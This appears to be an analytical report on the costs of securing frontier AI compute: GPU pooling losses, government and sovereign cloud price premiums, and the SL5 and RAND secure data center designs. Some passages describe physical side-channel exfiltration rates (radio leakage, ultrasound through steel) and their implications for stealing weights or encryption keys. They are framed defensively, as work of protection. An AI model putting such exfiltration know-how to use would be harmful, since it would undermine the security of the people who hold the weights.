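Alibaba's model marketplace, which offers hundreds of language models, also provides evidence for pooling. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% of the models received only 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

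Sharing GPUs among such models is hard because each request takes a long time. In one example, 100 models each receive a request about every 27 seconds, and a request takes about 17 seconds. Around 46 of the models are then active at any moment, although all 100 together receive fewer than four requests per second. A system that changes models only after finishing a request needs a GPU for nearly every active model. Aegaeon can switch models between tokens, so several models can take turns on one GPU while all of their customers keep receiving text. In tests, one GPU could serve up to seven models.

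In production, Aegaeon served 47 models on 213 GPUs, 82% fewer than the 1,192 those models had previously used. GPU utilization averaged 48.1% over 70 hours. Before the change, it had ranged from 13.3% for the least busy model to 33.9% for the busiest.

Much of the saving probably came from letting all 47 models share one reserve of GPUs, because fitting several models onto one GPU cannot explain all of it. Twenty-eight of the models needed one GPU per copy and 19 needed four, so a single copy of each would have taken just 104 GPUs. The original 1,192 must have included many extra copies, presumably to handle bursts in demand and failures.

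A frontier developer runs a few very busy models rather than hundreds of quiet ones, so it would lose far less than 82% to isolation. A cloud provider that moved a long list of specialized models into a secured zone could lose far more than a frontier developer would. Encryption would increase the loss, because it slows the frequent model swapping that this kind of pooling relies on.

*SageServe* (2025) covers four models in three regions, which is closer to a large developer's situation. The system forecasts traffic and adjusts the number of copies of each model in each region. It cut GPU-hours by 25% on a week of production traffic with over 10 million requests. An isolated zone could still use the forecasts, but it could not move load to a region outside its boundary. The freed hours are also useful only if other work can fill them, which is easier to arrange in a public cloud than in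 a sealed cluster.

### Stranded GPUs and separate reserves

Even when a cluster has enough idle GPUs for a job, they may be too spread out for the job to use. Li and colleagues counted how many additional 128-GPU jobs would fit on Alibaba's idle GPUs. The idle NVIDIA H20s could hold 32 jobs if each job could use GPUs anywhere in the cluster, but only 17 if each job's GPUs had to share a network switch. For A100s, the same restriction reduced the number from eight to zero. A security boundary would leave GPUs unusable in the same way, although a security zone would normally be much larger than the 256–512 GPUs on one of these switches.

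Such leftovers lower utilization more in small clusters, because each partly filled server is a larger share of the total. *Kant* (2025), which describes a scheduling system for AI clusters, reports this pattern, but also an allocation ratio of about 93% in an inference cluster on the order of a hundred GPUs when demand was close to capacity. A small cluster can therefore stay nearly full if it has enough suitable work.

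Separate zones also need separate spare parts. No published record seems to isolate this cost, but the square-root rule gives a rough estimate. Suppose each of ten zones has 1,000 servers, of which ten are broken at any time. With β = 2, each zone would keep about 17 spares, for a total of 170, while a shared store would need 120. The extra 50 spares equal only 0.5% of the 10,000 servers. The difference is proportionally larger for parts that rarely fail, since every zone needs at least one of each.

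Reserves for the loss of an entire site can cost much more. A service running on five equal sites that can take over one another's traffic needs 25% more capacity than its peak load to survive the loss of one. With two sites, it needs 100% more, because each must be able to carry the full peak load. A developer that served its most protected model from two secured sites would have to buy that reserve, accept reduced service after a failure, or fall back on a less protected model elsewhere. Flexible jobs inside the zone could use the reserve until it was needed, if they could stop quickly.

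### Resale and the end of a project

The owner of an ordinary cluster can rent it out when its plans change. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites, partly because of network delays and mismatched chips, and rented the facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Smaller companies also rent out computing power. Brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI startups were quietly looking for ways out of commitments they no longer needed.

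A secured cluster is harder to hand over to a new user. The owner would first have to remove weights and logs, and might not want outsiders to learn how the site's defenses work. If the next user also needed high security, it would have to inspect hardware that someone else had controlled. A cluster that stood empty for three months between projects, once in a five-year life, would lose 5% of its capacity. At the price Anthropic pays for Colossus 1, the lost rent would be $3.75 billion.

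Selling idle overnight capacity is different from renting out a whole data center for months. If isolation prevents overnight sales, a developer that never makes them loses no revenue.

### Clusters that are already dedicated

The main objection to all these estimates is that frontier developers already have dedicated clusters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta among the companies with training clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Li and colleagues excluded the initial training of very large models from their study because it typically runs on dedicated hardware. Even in their shared cluster, training kept GPUs about equally busy day and night. Putting a security boundary around a cluster that runs one job for months should barely change its utilization.

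High demand strengthens the objection. A company that has to ration its customers' usage and rent a competitor's data center probably has plenty of work waiting for any free GPU. Any hours its reserved clusters would have spent idle anyway belong in the baseline.

Even when a cluster belongs to one company, the teams inside it share the GPUs. The Information describes training as bursty, with heavy use followed by quieter periods while researchers study the results. Another team can use the GPUs during those pauses unless a security boundary keeps it out. Anthropic's peak-hour limits also show that a developer can be short of GPUs in the morning and have some free at night.

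The number and purpose of the zones therefore matter more than whether the hardware is dedicated. A zone for one long training run might keep relative utilization near 1. A zone that combines inference with a steady supply of flexible work might reach 0.95, while an inference-only zone could fall to 0.77, as in the earlier example. With a 5% price premium and a 10% throughput loss, the cost multiplier would be about 1.17 for the training zone, 1.23 for the mixed zone and 1.52 for inference only.

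## Published prices of government, sovereign and isolated clouds

Cloud providers sell more isolated versions of their ordinary services and publish many of the prices, so the price premium is the easiest part of the cost multiplier to look up. In August 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charged about 4% more for GPU servers in its US government regions than in its ordinary US ones. Premiums on other services and in other isolated clouds were mostly 15–25%. All of these clouds connect to the internet, so none of the premiums covers the cost of the air gap that RAND placed at SL5.

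### Four kinds of cloud region

A region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as a unit. A commercial region is an ordinary multi-tenant cloud, in which only software keeps customers' data apart.

A government region offers many of the cloud provider's usual services from separate sites. AWS describes GovCloud, its version for US government work, as physically isolated from its other regions, with a separate network that only vetted US citizens may administer. It recommends GovCloud for unclassified data, including sensitive material. Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Government.

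A sovereign region puts the cloud under local control. This addresses legal and political risks more than hacking, mainly the risk that a foreign government or company could read the data or cut off the service. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. According to tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026), only EU-based AWS staff operate it, and AWS designed it to keep running without the other AWS regions.

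Providers build air-gapped regions for secret and top-secret government work. Some also sell air-gapped appliances, which are servers that run the provider's cloud software at the customer's site.

### Prices for the same product

A fair comparison of government and ordinary cloud prices needs the same machine and type of contract, preferably in the same part of the country. For GPUs, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists what AWS customers pay in advance to reserve a GPU server for a fixed period, both in GovCloud and in the ordinary regions in Virginia and Oregon. GovCloud's regions are also in the eastern and northwestern United States, so differences in land and electricity prices should be small.

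The table also includes prices from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, a service that runs AI models for customers, and from Microsoft's *Fast and highly scalable data exploration service*. The European prices come from tecRacer, a cloud consultancy that compared the new region with Frankfurt and converted euros to dollars.

| Product | Date | Commercial price | Isolated price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
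| Server with eight B300 GPUs, per hour | August 2026 | $112.32 | $117.00 (AWS GovCloud) | 4.2% |
| Server with eight B200 GPUs, per hour | August 2026 | $98.84 | $102.96 (AWS GovCloud) | 4.2% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super, per million output tokens | August 2026 | $0.65 | $0.78 (AWS GovCloud) | 20% |
| Data exploration service, per core-hour | August 2025 | $0.110 | $0.138 (Azure Government) | 25% |
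| Small Linux server, per month | January 2026 | $36.74 | $42.19 (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | 15% |
| PostgreSQL database server, per month | January 2026 | $1,443.50 | $1,659.70 (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | 15% |

The two GPU rows are the most relevant to a frontier developer. With a 10% throughput loss and 95% relative utilization, a 4.2% premium gives a cost multiplier of about 1.22, and a 25% premium would give 1.46. AWS planned to revise its GPU prices in October 2026, so the gap may have changed since. The European premium is weak evidence of what AI computing would cost there, because that cloud had no GPU servers at launch.

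AWS charges a 20% premium for tokens in GovCloud but only 4% for GPUs. Idle time may explain the difference, because a customer who reserves a server pays for its idle hours, while AWS pays for them when it sells tokens. If AWS set both prices in proportion to its costs, a 13% lower output per GPU-hour in GovCloud would account for the gap. But the same tokens cost $0.78 in Frankfurt, an ordinary commercial region, and $1.01 in London, so the 20% may just be how AWS prices regions outside its main US ones. In either case, the formula should not use the token premium as a price premium, because a token price already includes the provider's idle time and any loss of speed.

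Location can change the price more than government isolation does. In the same August list, a server with eight H100s cost 10% more in AWS's ordinary US regions than in London or Tokyo. CloudPrice's *Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5* lists an eight-H100 server at $98.32 to $186.61 an hour across 24 Azure regions, although some of those may be government regions.

Comparisons with a provider's cheapest region therefore exaggerate the premium. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)* and *GovCloud (US-East)* list the two regions at 10.0% and 17.8% above AWS's cheapest region for a common set of servers. The regions rank 17th and 27th cheapest of 36, so many commercial regions cost as much or more. Azure's government region in Arizona costs 31.0% more than Azure's cheapest region, according to CloudPrice, but 40 of Azure's 58 regions cost even more.

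### Euros, dollars and the European premium

european.cloud compared the prices of storage, a server and a database, and found all three slightly cheaper in the European Sovereign Cloud than in Frankfurt. It probably compared euro prices with dollar prices without converting them. In tecRacer's figures, the small server costs €36.26 in the sovereign cloud and $36.74 in Frankfurt. Without conversion, the sovereign cloud looks 1% cheaper, but €36.26 was worth $42.19 at the time.

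The premium therefore changes with the exchange rate unless AWS adjusts its prices. It was 15% when a euro bought about $1.16, but would be about 23% at $1.25 and would disappear at $1.00. Futurum Group's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* reports that AWS estimated a premium of 10–15%.

AWS probably started from a flat 15% markup. Some of its charges have no premium, such as the fee for letting a small server exceed its normal share of processor time. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists this fee at €0.0429 per processor-hour in the sovereign cloud, and AWS's *Amazon EC2* lists it at $0.05 in commercial regions. The two prices are equal at an exchange rate of about $1.165 per euro. Adding 15% to the Frankfurt server price and converting at that rate gives €36.27, within a cent of the server's actual price in the sovereign cloud.

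### What the premium pays for

AWS describes several sources of extra cost but does not say how much each adds to the premium. Staffing is the most obvious. Since June 2026, full-time employees who are US citizens on US soil have provided all GovCloud technical support, at all hours (AWS, 2026). GovCloud therefore has to recruit from a smaller group of people and staff a night shift in the US, whereas an ordinary support service can pass calls at night to colleagues in another time zone.

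Separate systems also add costs. The European Sovereign Cloud has its own systems for control, billing and customer identity. In a presentation, AWS also listed a dedicated security operations center, a copy of the source code and separate subsidiaries for infrastructure, research and certificates. The investment in Brandenburg is €7.8 billion, according to a DEV Community summary of an AWS talk. That sum isn't the cost of sovereignty alone, because it also covers what any new region would need.

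AWS also duplicates some compliance work. AWS says that FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, has issued separate authorizations for GovCloud and for AWS's ordinary eastern and western US regions. AWS has to maintain both, but since the ordinary regions also went through this process, only the additional work for GovCloud can explain any of the premium.

All of these costs weigh more heavily on a small region. Tyler Technologies warns customers in *AWS GovCloud (US) vs. AWS Standard (US)* that GovCloud costs more and that its smaller pool of workloads can limit scaling. The company, which sells software to state and local governments, argues that most of them don't need GovCloud. GovCloud also offers fewer server types, with 54% of AWS's range in its western region and 39% in its eastern one.

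Weak competition could raise prices further, since buyers with strict security rules have fewer suppliers. The price lists do not measure this directly, but they suggest that AWS sets some premiums by policy instead of calculating the extra cost of each service. All four NVIDIA models cost exactly 20% more in GovCloud. In Europe, tecRacer found an increase of about 15% for all six services it checked, including storage, servers and databases. Isolation probably would not raise AWS's costs by the same percentage for every service.

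AWS seems to have done little to strengthen defenses against hackers when it opened GovCloud in 2011. It wrote at the time that it had restricted access to US persons and required a particular network setup, but had otherwise left its usual operations unchanged. It considered the security of its existing regions good enough already. AWS has since added requirements, such as the rules for support staff, but a 4% premium is still mainly evidence about the price of separation and vetting, and much weaker evidence about the price of moving from SL3 to SL5.

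### Secret and top-secret regions

Air-gapped regions now offer fairly modern GPUs. Microsoft (2025) announced H200 servers for its Azure Secret and Top Secret clouds and said it was expanding GPU capacity there. The company refers interested customers to their account team, so the announcement can't be used to calculate a premium. AWS's *The Trusted Cloud for Government* also advertises services for secret and top-secret work.

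Researchers can't work out the premium for GPUs in government clouds from a contract's total value alone. Government cloud contracts can cover storage, software, support and computing over several years, and a published total may be a spending ceiling that the government never reaches. Researchers would need the price of a particular machine, the length of the commitment and a commercial price from the same date.

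The GovCloud premium is a poor estimate of the premium for a secret region, because a secret region may spread its extra costs over far fewer machines. If a site needs 500 additional guards, vetted administrators and auditors at $250,000 each per year, they add $125 million a year, whether the site has 10,000 GPUs or 500,000. The table compares this added cost with a normal cost of $3 per GPU-hour.

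| GPUs at the site | Added cost per GPU-hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.43 | 48% |
| 100,000 | $0.14 | 5% |
| 500,000 | $0.03 | 1% |

A larger site would need more staff, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, a frontier developer would not necessarily have to pay the same high percentage premium as in a small government region. It might pay a premium like that for a small pilot and much less for a full-sized cluster.

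### From list price to cost

Contract length affects the price of a GPU far more than GovCloud's isolation does. In April 2026, Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* listed an ordinary AWS server with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour on demand, or $23.78 with a three-year commitment. Comparing an on-demand secured server with a commercial server on a three-year commitment would therefore create an apparent premium of 131% from the contract alone.

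Scarcity also affects prices. AWS charged $31.46 an hour for short reservations of the same kind of server in Ohio in March 2025 and $41.53 in August 2026, an increase of 32%. AWS says these prices follow supply and demand, and the cost of running an H100 is very unlikely to have risen by as much.

The provider's profit margin makes it hard to work backward from a premium to a cost. Suppose a commercial server costs a provider $60 to run and sells for $100, and isolation raises the cost by 10%, to $66. The premium depends on how the provider sets the new price:

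- If it keeps its $40 profit, the price rises to $106, a premium of 6%.
- If it keeps profit at 40% of the price, the price rises to $110, a premium of 10%.
- If competition is weak and it can charge $120, the premium is 20%.

AWS's costs could therefore be higher in GovCloud by a larger percentage than the 4.2% price premium. With this example's invented margin and the same profit per server, they would be 7% higher. AWS could also accept a lower profit on GovCloud GPUs to attract customers for its other services.

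Large buyers rarely pay the list price. AWS's *Welcome to DHS Cumulus Portal for Amazon Web Services*, a page for a Department of Homeland Security contract, describes a contract discount on AWS's public prices. The same percentage discount on commercial and isolated servers would leave the premium unchanged. But if a developer negotiated 30% off commercial servers and only 10% off GovCloud servers, the 4.2% premium would become 34%.

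Procurement records don't show the provider's costs either. IBM sells Azure Government services through a federal price list that gives hourly rates for individual virtual machines (IBM, 2024). These rates are what an agency pays a reseller, and they include a procurement fee, so they are even further from Microsoft's costs.

Providers can also charge separately for encryption. AWS adds 10% of the on-demand price for turning on SEV-SNP, a feature of certain AMD processors that encrypts the CPU's memory. Long-term discounts do not reduce the fee, so a customer who gets the server at half price pays an extra 20% of the discounted price. The fee applies to servers without GPUs and comes on top of any throughput loss. A developer that owned the processors would not pay it, but would still have to set up and maintain the encryption.

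A developer that builds its own secure site avoids the cloud provider's margin but has to pay for construction, guards, vetted administrators and audits itself. It can compare those expenses with the GovCloud premium, which was 58.5 cents per B300 per hour at August 2026 list prices, or about $512 million for 100,000 GPUs reserved all year.

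## Design standards for air-gapped and physically hardened data centers

A developer that builds its own secure site can start from two recent designs. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers training, research and inference, while RAND's design covers only inference. By rough calculation, a secure building costs a few percent as much as the computers inside it. The restrictions on software, staff and connections are harder to price and probably cost more, because they slow research and repairs.

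### The SL5 Network and its enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect that developer's best model to be worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. Their SL5 Network therefore has no connection to outside networks and no public-facing parts. A company that followed the draft could not sell access to its most protected model over the internet, and the lost revenue could exceed the cost of all other requirements.

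The network can span several sites, including data centers and an office in San Francisco. Weight Enclaves within it hold every system that works directly with the protected weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into how the model works. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Large transfers between them travel on encrypted drives, which may rule out training across sites. The enclaves also divide a developer's GPUs into zones that cannot easily take over one another's work, so some GPUs may sit idle.

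The air gap makes it slower to bring anything in. All outside data, including training data, prompts, images and code, first enters a physically separate staging area, where automated tools screen it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. People then review what the tools flag. If a developer brought in a million files a day, the tools flagged one in 1,000, and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 83 hours a day, or about ten full-time jobs. If the tools flagged one in 100, reviewing every flagged file would take about 100 full-time jobs, though the draft lets a company review a sample instead. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools cannot stop a sophisticated attacker, so it is unclear how much protection this work would provide.

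### Signed code and double encryption

GPUs in an enclave run only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, as researchers often do to track down bugs. Much AI software also compiles new GPU programs while it runs, and engineers would have to compile and sign those in advance.

Delays in signing could be expensive during a large training run. Suppose a software fault stops a run on 100,000 GPUs once a week, and testing and signing the fix takes four hours longer than it would elsewhere. At $3 per GPU-hour, each delay costs $1.2 million, and relative utilization falls to about 0.98.

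The rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 Network. Code that has not passed full human review, including experiments that an AI model has designed and written, can run there on confined machines with few privileges. Research that doesn't need the protected weights could therefore continue at closer to normal speed. A new training method for the protected model would still need to be tested and signed.

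Connections between sites need two network encryptors in series at each end, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Both products must meet FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, at Level 3 or higher. The company has to buy and update two products instead of one and manage keys for both, and the link stops if any device fails. If each device works 99.9% of the time, a link would be down for about 18 hours a year with one encryptor at each end and about 35 hours with two. A backup path would prevent most of this downtime but needs four more encryptors.

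Traffic that leaves an enclave's secure building also has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary US rules for secret facilities require this conduit only for unencrypted traffic. The extra cost is small for two buildings on one campus but would grow with distance.

### Working inside a Red Zone

ICD 705 is the US intelligence community's directive for building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms in which people handle secret information. Thiergart and colleagues apply parts of ICD 705 to what they call Red Zones, which contain every system with network access to protected information. A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, sound insulation, and normally no windows. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden, so researchers would have to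 type or leave the room to communicate with colleagues at another site.

Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if protected material is locked in approved containers, or within five minutes if it is not. A hall of running computers would presumably fall under the five-minute rule, so guards would need to be on or very near the site at all hours.

Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present. Everyone else, including a repair technician from the chip's manufacturer, needs a cleared escort throughout. The company rechecks its cleared staff every 13 months.

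Adding a second person to every repair crew costs little compared with the GPUs. Filling one position around the clock takes about five people, so ten two-person crews need about 100 people, half of them for the second position. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, those 50 people add $12.5 million a year, about 0.5% of the $2.6 billion that 100,000 GPUs cost annually at $3 an hour each.

Slower repairs could cost more than the staff. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. If one eight-GPU server failed every hour and each repair took 12 hours longer because of the access rules, a 100,000-GPU site would lose 0.1% of its capacity. If opening a shielded rack meant shutting down all 72 of its GPUs, the loss would be 0.9%. They also note that one failure can halt a weeks-long training run, so the operator would need spare servers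 already running inside the enclave.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's design is less flexible, but its parts are easier to check. It divides the data center into strictly separated areas and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a detector at the other, with no return path. Since the sender can't get confirmation that a message has arrived, the operator has to send extra copies or tolerate some losses.

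RAND also calls for formal verification of the most critical components and of the protocols that connect the separate areas, which means proving mathematically that they meet their specifications. Such proofs are easier for small, simple components. Changing a component can require a new proof, which is one reason to keep the software fixed.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar set of choices. Comer and Young started from the losses that an AI data center's owner must avoid, then removed every feature they could. Their slides list the choices without costs, so the right-hand column below is inferred.

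| Choice | Likely burden |
|---|---|
| Service that tolerates delays and interruptions | Unsuitable for live chat; idle hardware during interruptions |
| Fixed software and no networking | Late access to new models and faster software |
| Custom equipment for one purpose | Longer design time and fewer suppliers |
| Restricted physical deliveries | Slower repairs and upgrades |
| Few people on site | More spare hardware to cover unrepaired failures |

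Freezing a data center's software can be surprisingly expensive. In Asad and Grunseid's before-and-after test of their SGLang patch, a site that had frozen its software before the patch would have needed 54% more encrypted GPUs to produce the same output. The loss would be greatest for developers who benefit most from frequent updates.

RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit the design's general use and recommends it for settings such as emergency response. An emergency service might accept an older model if it was sure nobody had tampered with it, but a commercial chatbot probably couldn't compete under the same restrictions.

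Comer and Young argue that adding security controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". Thiergart and colleagues' draft takes roughly that approach, adding requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a general US catalog of security controls. It leaves room for training and research but relies on large numbers of people following demanding procedures and on chip features that current products lack. RAND's design needs only proven technology, but it is not yet ready to build, and RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step.

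### Why CC mode falls short of SL5

The SL5 draft requires each GPU to protect its own data even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Data should arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the GPU, and leave encrypted again. The GPU, rather than the CPU, should control who can read its memory.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU. The driver that shares a key with the GPU runs inside that TEE, so an attacker who broke into it could reach the data on its way to the GPU. A developer therefore has to trust two complicated chips, often from different manufacturers.

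Commercial confidential computing is also not designed to stop physical attacks. Because the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, someone with enough time and equipment might be able to read them by tampering with the hardware. SL5 calls for protection around the computing cores and the memory, which could include erasing secrets when the chip detects tampering.

Even with signed code, an intruder might leak data by combining permitted operations, each harmless alone, in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the chip's firmware checks the order of operations and developers don't have to trust the CPU. The other is to merge many operations into larger programs and verify that the programs cannot leak data, separately or together. This needs no help from the chip's manufacturer but adds engineering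 work. Merging might also recover some speed, because CC mode adds a delay every time the CPU submits a program to the GPU.

Buyers also have trouble checking what is inside a chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the difficulty of auditing hardware is probably the biggest problem with TEEs. The SL5 draft asks companies to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery and to inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays.

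Benchmarks of CC mode therefore don't measure the performance of SL5 hardware. A GPU that controlled its own protection might be slower or faster, and nobody can measure it until a manufacturer builds one. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalize a chip's design, so developers need to request them years ahead. Until then, guards and locked rooms have to compensate for the protections missing from the chips.

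### Monitoring at AI data rates

Security teams normally look for intruders by inspecting network traffic and keeping logs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines whether widely used standards suit data centers that train frontier models for a single owner. It finds that these standards assume most of the important traffic crosses the data center's outer boundary. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between GPUs, and the usual monitoring tools may not keep up with it.

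If each of 100,000 GPUs has a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, together they can send about 5 petabytes per second. An egress limit of 0.2 terabytes a day averages 2.3 megabytes per second, about two billion times less, so inspecting everything that leaves an enclave is far easier than inspecting the traffic inside it. A monitor on the links between chips would also see only encrypted data, because SL5 requires encryption inside the enclave as well.

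According to Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, operators need automatic logs of every point where someone or something touches data, but collecting them must not slow down the computing. The draft recommends extensive monitoring but doesn't estimate how much capacity the monitoring would use. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to other work.

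Responding to an alarm may cost more than monitoring. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the value of lost computing time complicates any decision to contain an intrusion. Pausing 100,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each costs $300,000 an hour. A two-hour pause each week for a false alarm would take 1.2% of the cluster's time, so operators will be tempted to wait for stronger evidence.

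The foundation also recommends applying the strictest protection to the networks that administrators use to control servers, and monitoring them where possible, since an intruder there could spread across a whole cluster. These networks carry far less traffic than the links between GPUs, so they should be much more practical to monitor.

### The price of a secure room

The most detailed public cost model is old and applies to military offices. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014, expresses the extra cost of a secure space as a multiple of what an ordinary office building costs per square foot. For spaces of at least 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 square meters) in the United States, its factors add up as follows:

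| Type of secure space | Extra construction | Extra security labor |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium threat, no electromagnetic shielding | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Highest threat, no electromagnetic shielding | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Highest threat, with electromagnetic shielding | 1.4 | 1.3 |

These costs are added to the cost of the ordinary building. At the highest threat level, shielding a space adds 2.7 times the price of an office, bringing the total to 3.7 times that price. Much of the labor cost depends on how closely security staff must watch the construction, because a spy among the workers could plant a device in the walls.

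In the guidance's worked example, a 7,500-square-foot secure area without shielding adds $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security labor, or about $4,600 per square meter in total at 2012 prices. In a friendly foreign country, the total added cost is 82% higher, mostly because security labor costs more than twice as much.

More recently, Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* put the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot (roughly $3,800 to $10,800 per square meter). It also reported that a 2025 update to ICD 705 was likely to add more protection against electromagnetic leaks, which could raise prices.

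These figures should apply fairly well to the offices in an SL5 Network. If 1,000 researchers each need 150 square feet of secure space, the space would cost about $53 million to $150 million.

A data hall holds far more expensive equipment per square foot. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) assumes a price of $4 million for a 72-GPU rack, so 100,000 GPUs would cost about $5.6 billion. If each rack needs 100 square feet of secure space, including aisles and supporting equipment, the hall would cost $139 million at $1,000 per square foot, or 2.5% of the price of the racks. The Army's factors give a similar result if an ordinary office now costs $400 per square foot, since 2.7 times that is $1,080. The price premium would be less than 2.5% of a site's lifetime cost, because the racks are only part of that cost.

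### Shielding a liquid-cooled rack

These estimates are most likely to be too low on electromagnetic shielding. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are doing, and an intruder's software can use those signals to transmit data. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary computer memory sent 100 kilobits per second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. At that speed, 5 terabytes of weights would take almost 13 years. Hidden hardware could be much faster. Another team used ultrasound to send 17 megabits per second through thick steel, fast enough to move the weights in 27 days. A strict egress limit on the network cables would not stop such leaks.

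The SL5 draft requires racks with access to protected weights to meet NSA 94-106, a US specification for shielded enclosures. These enclosures reduce signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, letting through at most one ten-billionth of their power. Ordinary SCIF construction falls far short of this standard. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, explains that builders usually put metal foil between two layers of drywall, and the screws for the second layer pierce the foil. Most pipes and cables pass through without any treatment.

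Reaching 100 decibels of shielding requires a continuous metal enclosure with special doors, electrical filters and treated openings for every pipe, cable and air duct. An office needs few of these openings for its size, but a 72-GPU rack draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs coolant pipes and many optical cables. MIRI notes that strong airflow, high-power cabling and optical links would need complex handling to meet the specification. Liquid cooling reduces the need for large air vents, but the pipes and the water in them can carry signals out of the enclosure.

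There seems to be no public price for an enclosure that provides 100 decibels of shielding around a modern AI rack. Such a rack costs about $4 million, so the enclosure would have to cost $400,000 to add 10% to the price. Maintenance could matter more than the purchase price, because every repair requires opening the shield and then making sure it closes properly.

### Building in or retrofitting

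IAPS warns that some security features must be built in from the start because they cannot be added later. Chip features are the clearest example. Guo and Tomlinson also expect that designing for security early will lower the cost of fixing problems, although neither report quantifies the saving.

Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* describes the risk of starting to build a secure office before the official responsible for electromagnetic security has approved the design. If the official then requires waveguides in the ventilation system, which let air through but block radio signals, the project may face long delays or a complete redesign. Adamo's *As RF requirements for SCIFs become standard* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency advised builders to consider shielding all new SCIFs (secure facilities for handling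 classified information) to save money later. Adamo sells security services for such projects, so it benefits from early spending on them.

MIRI estimates that retrofitting data centers would cost much less than these warnings suggest. It proposes installing metal enclosures, power filters, sensors and radio jammers around groups of eight racks. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate comes from a three-week research project, assumes mass production, and leaves out guards and inspections. Inspecting ten racks for hidden devices by taking them apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

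Downtime could easily cost more than the parts. At $3 per GPU-hour, switching off eight racks to install the parts costs about $41,000 for a day or $290,000 for a week. Installing the parts before the racks arrive would avoid this expense.

MIRI also designed its defenses for a different purpose, which is to help inspectors catch a country that secretly breaks an AI treaty. The defenses tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, stealing 5 terabytes of weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second. The SL5 draft relies on encrypted drives for large transfers between enclaves, and a thief with the key could unlock a stolen drive. A cheap retrofit may therefore protect the weights from direct theft but not the keys.

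Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. If building in the protection adds 2.5% to the cost of a site and retrofitting would add 10%, a company that isn't sure it will need SL5 saves money on average by building it in when the chance of needing it is above 25%. Counting the value of an earlier start would lower that threshold.

### Open questions that could change the cost

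The SL5 draft is a first version, and its authors list many points that they have not settled. Outside bodies are also still discussing the draft. NIST (2026) put it on the program of a workshop on AI data center security, along with a RAND standard for SL3. Several of the open questions have a cheap answer and an expensive one:

| Question | Cheaper answer | More expensive answer |
|---|---|---|
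| How much signal must shielded racks block? | A reduced specification | The full 100 decibels |
| How separate must an enclave be? | Its own racks | Its own building |
| Can encryption secure a long-distance link against a leading state? | Enclaves exchange data over a network | Guarded drives carry all large transfers |
| Can secure areas share power and cooling? | Shared systems | Separate systems for each area |
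| Who certifies the building? | The company's security chief | Government inspectors |
| Can a company vet its own staff? | Private background checks | Government clearances |

Staffing could affect the speed of research the most. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a leading state, and they have not yet decided how to screen foreign employees. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. If 200 engineers each had to wait six months for a government clearance, the company would lose 100 engineer-years of work inside the enclave, and some of its foreign researchers might never get in.

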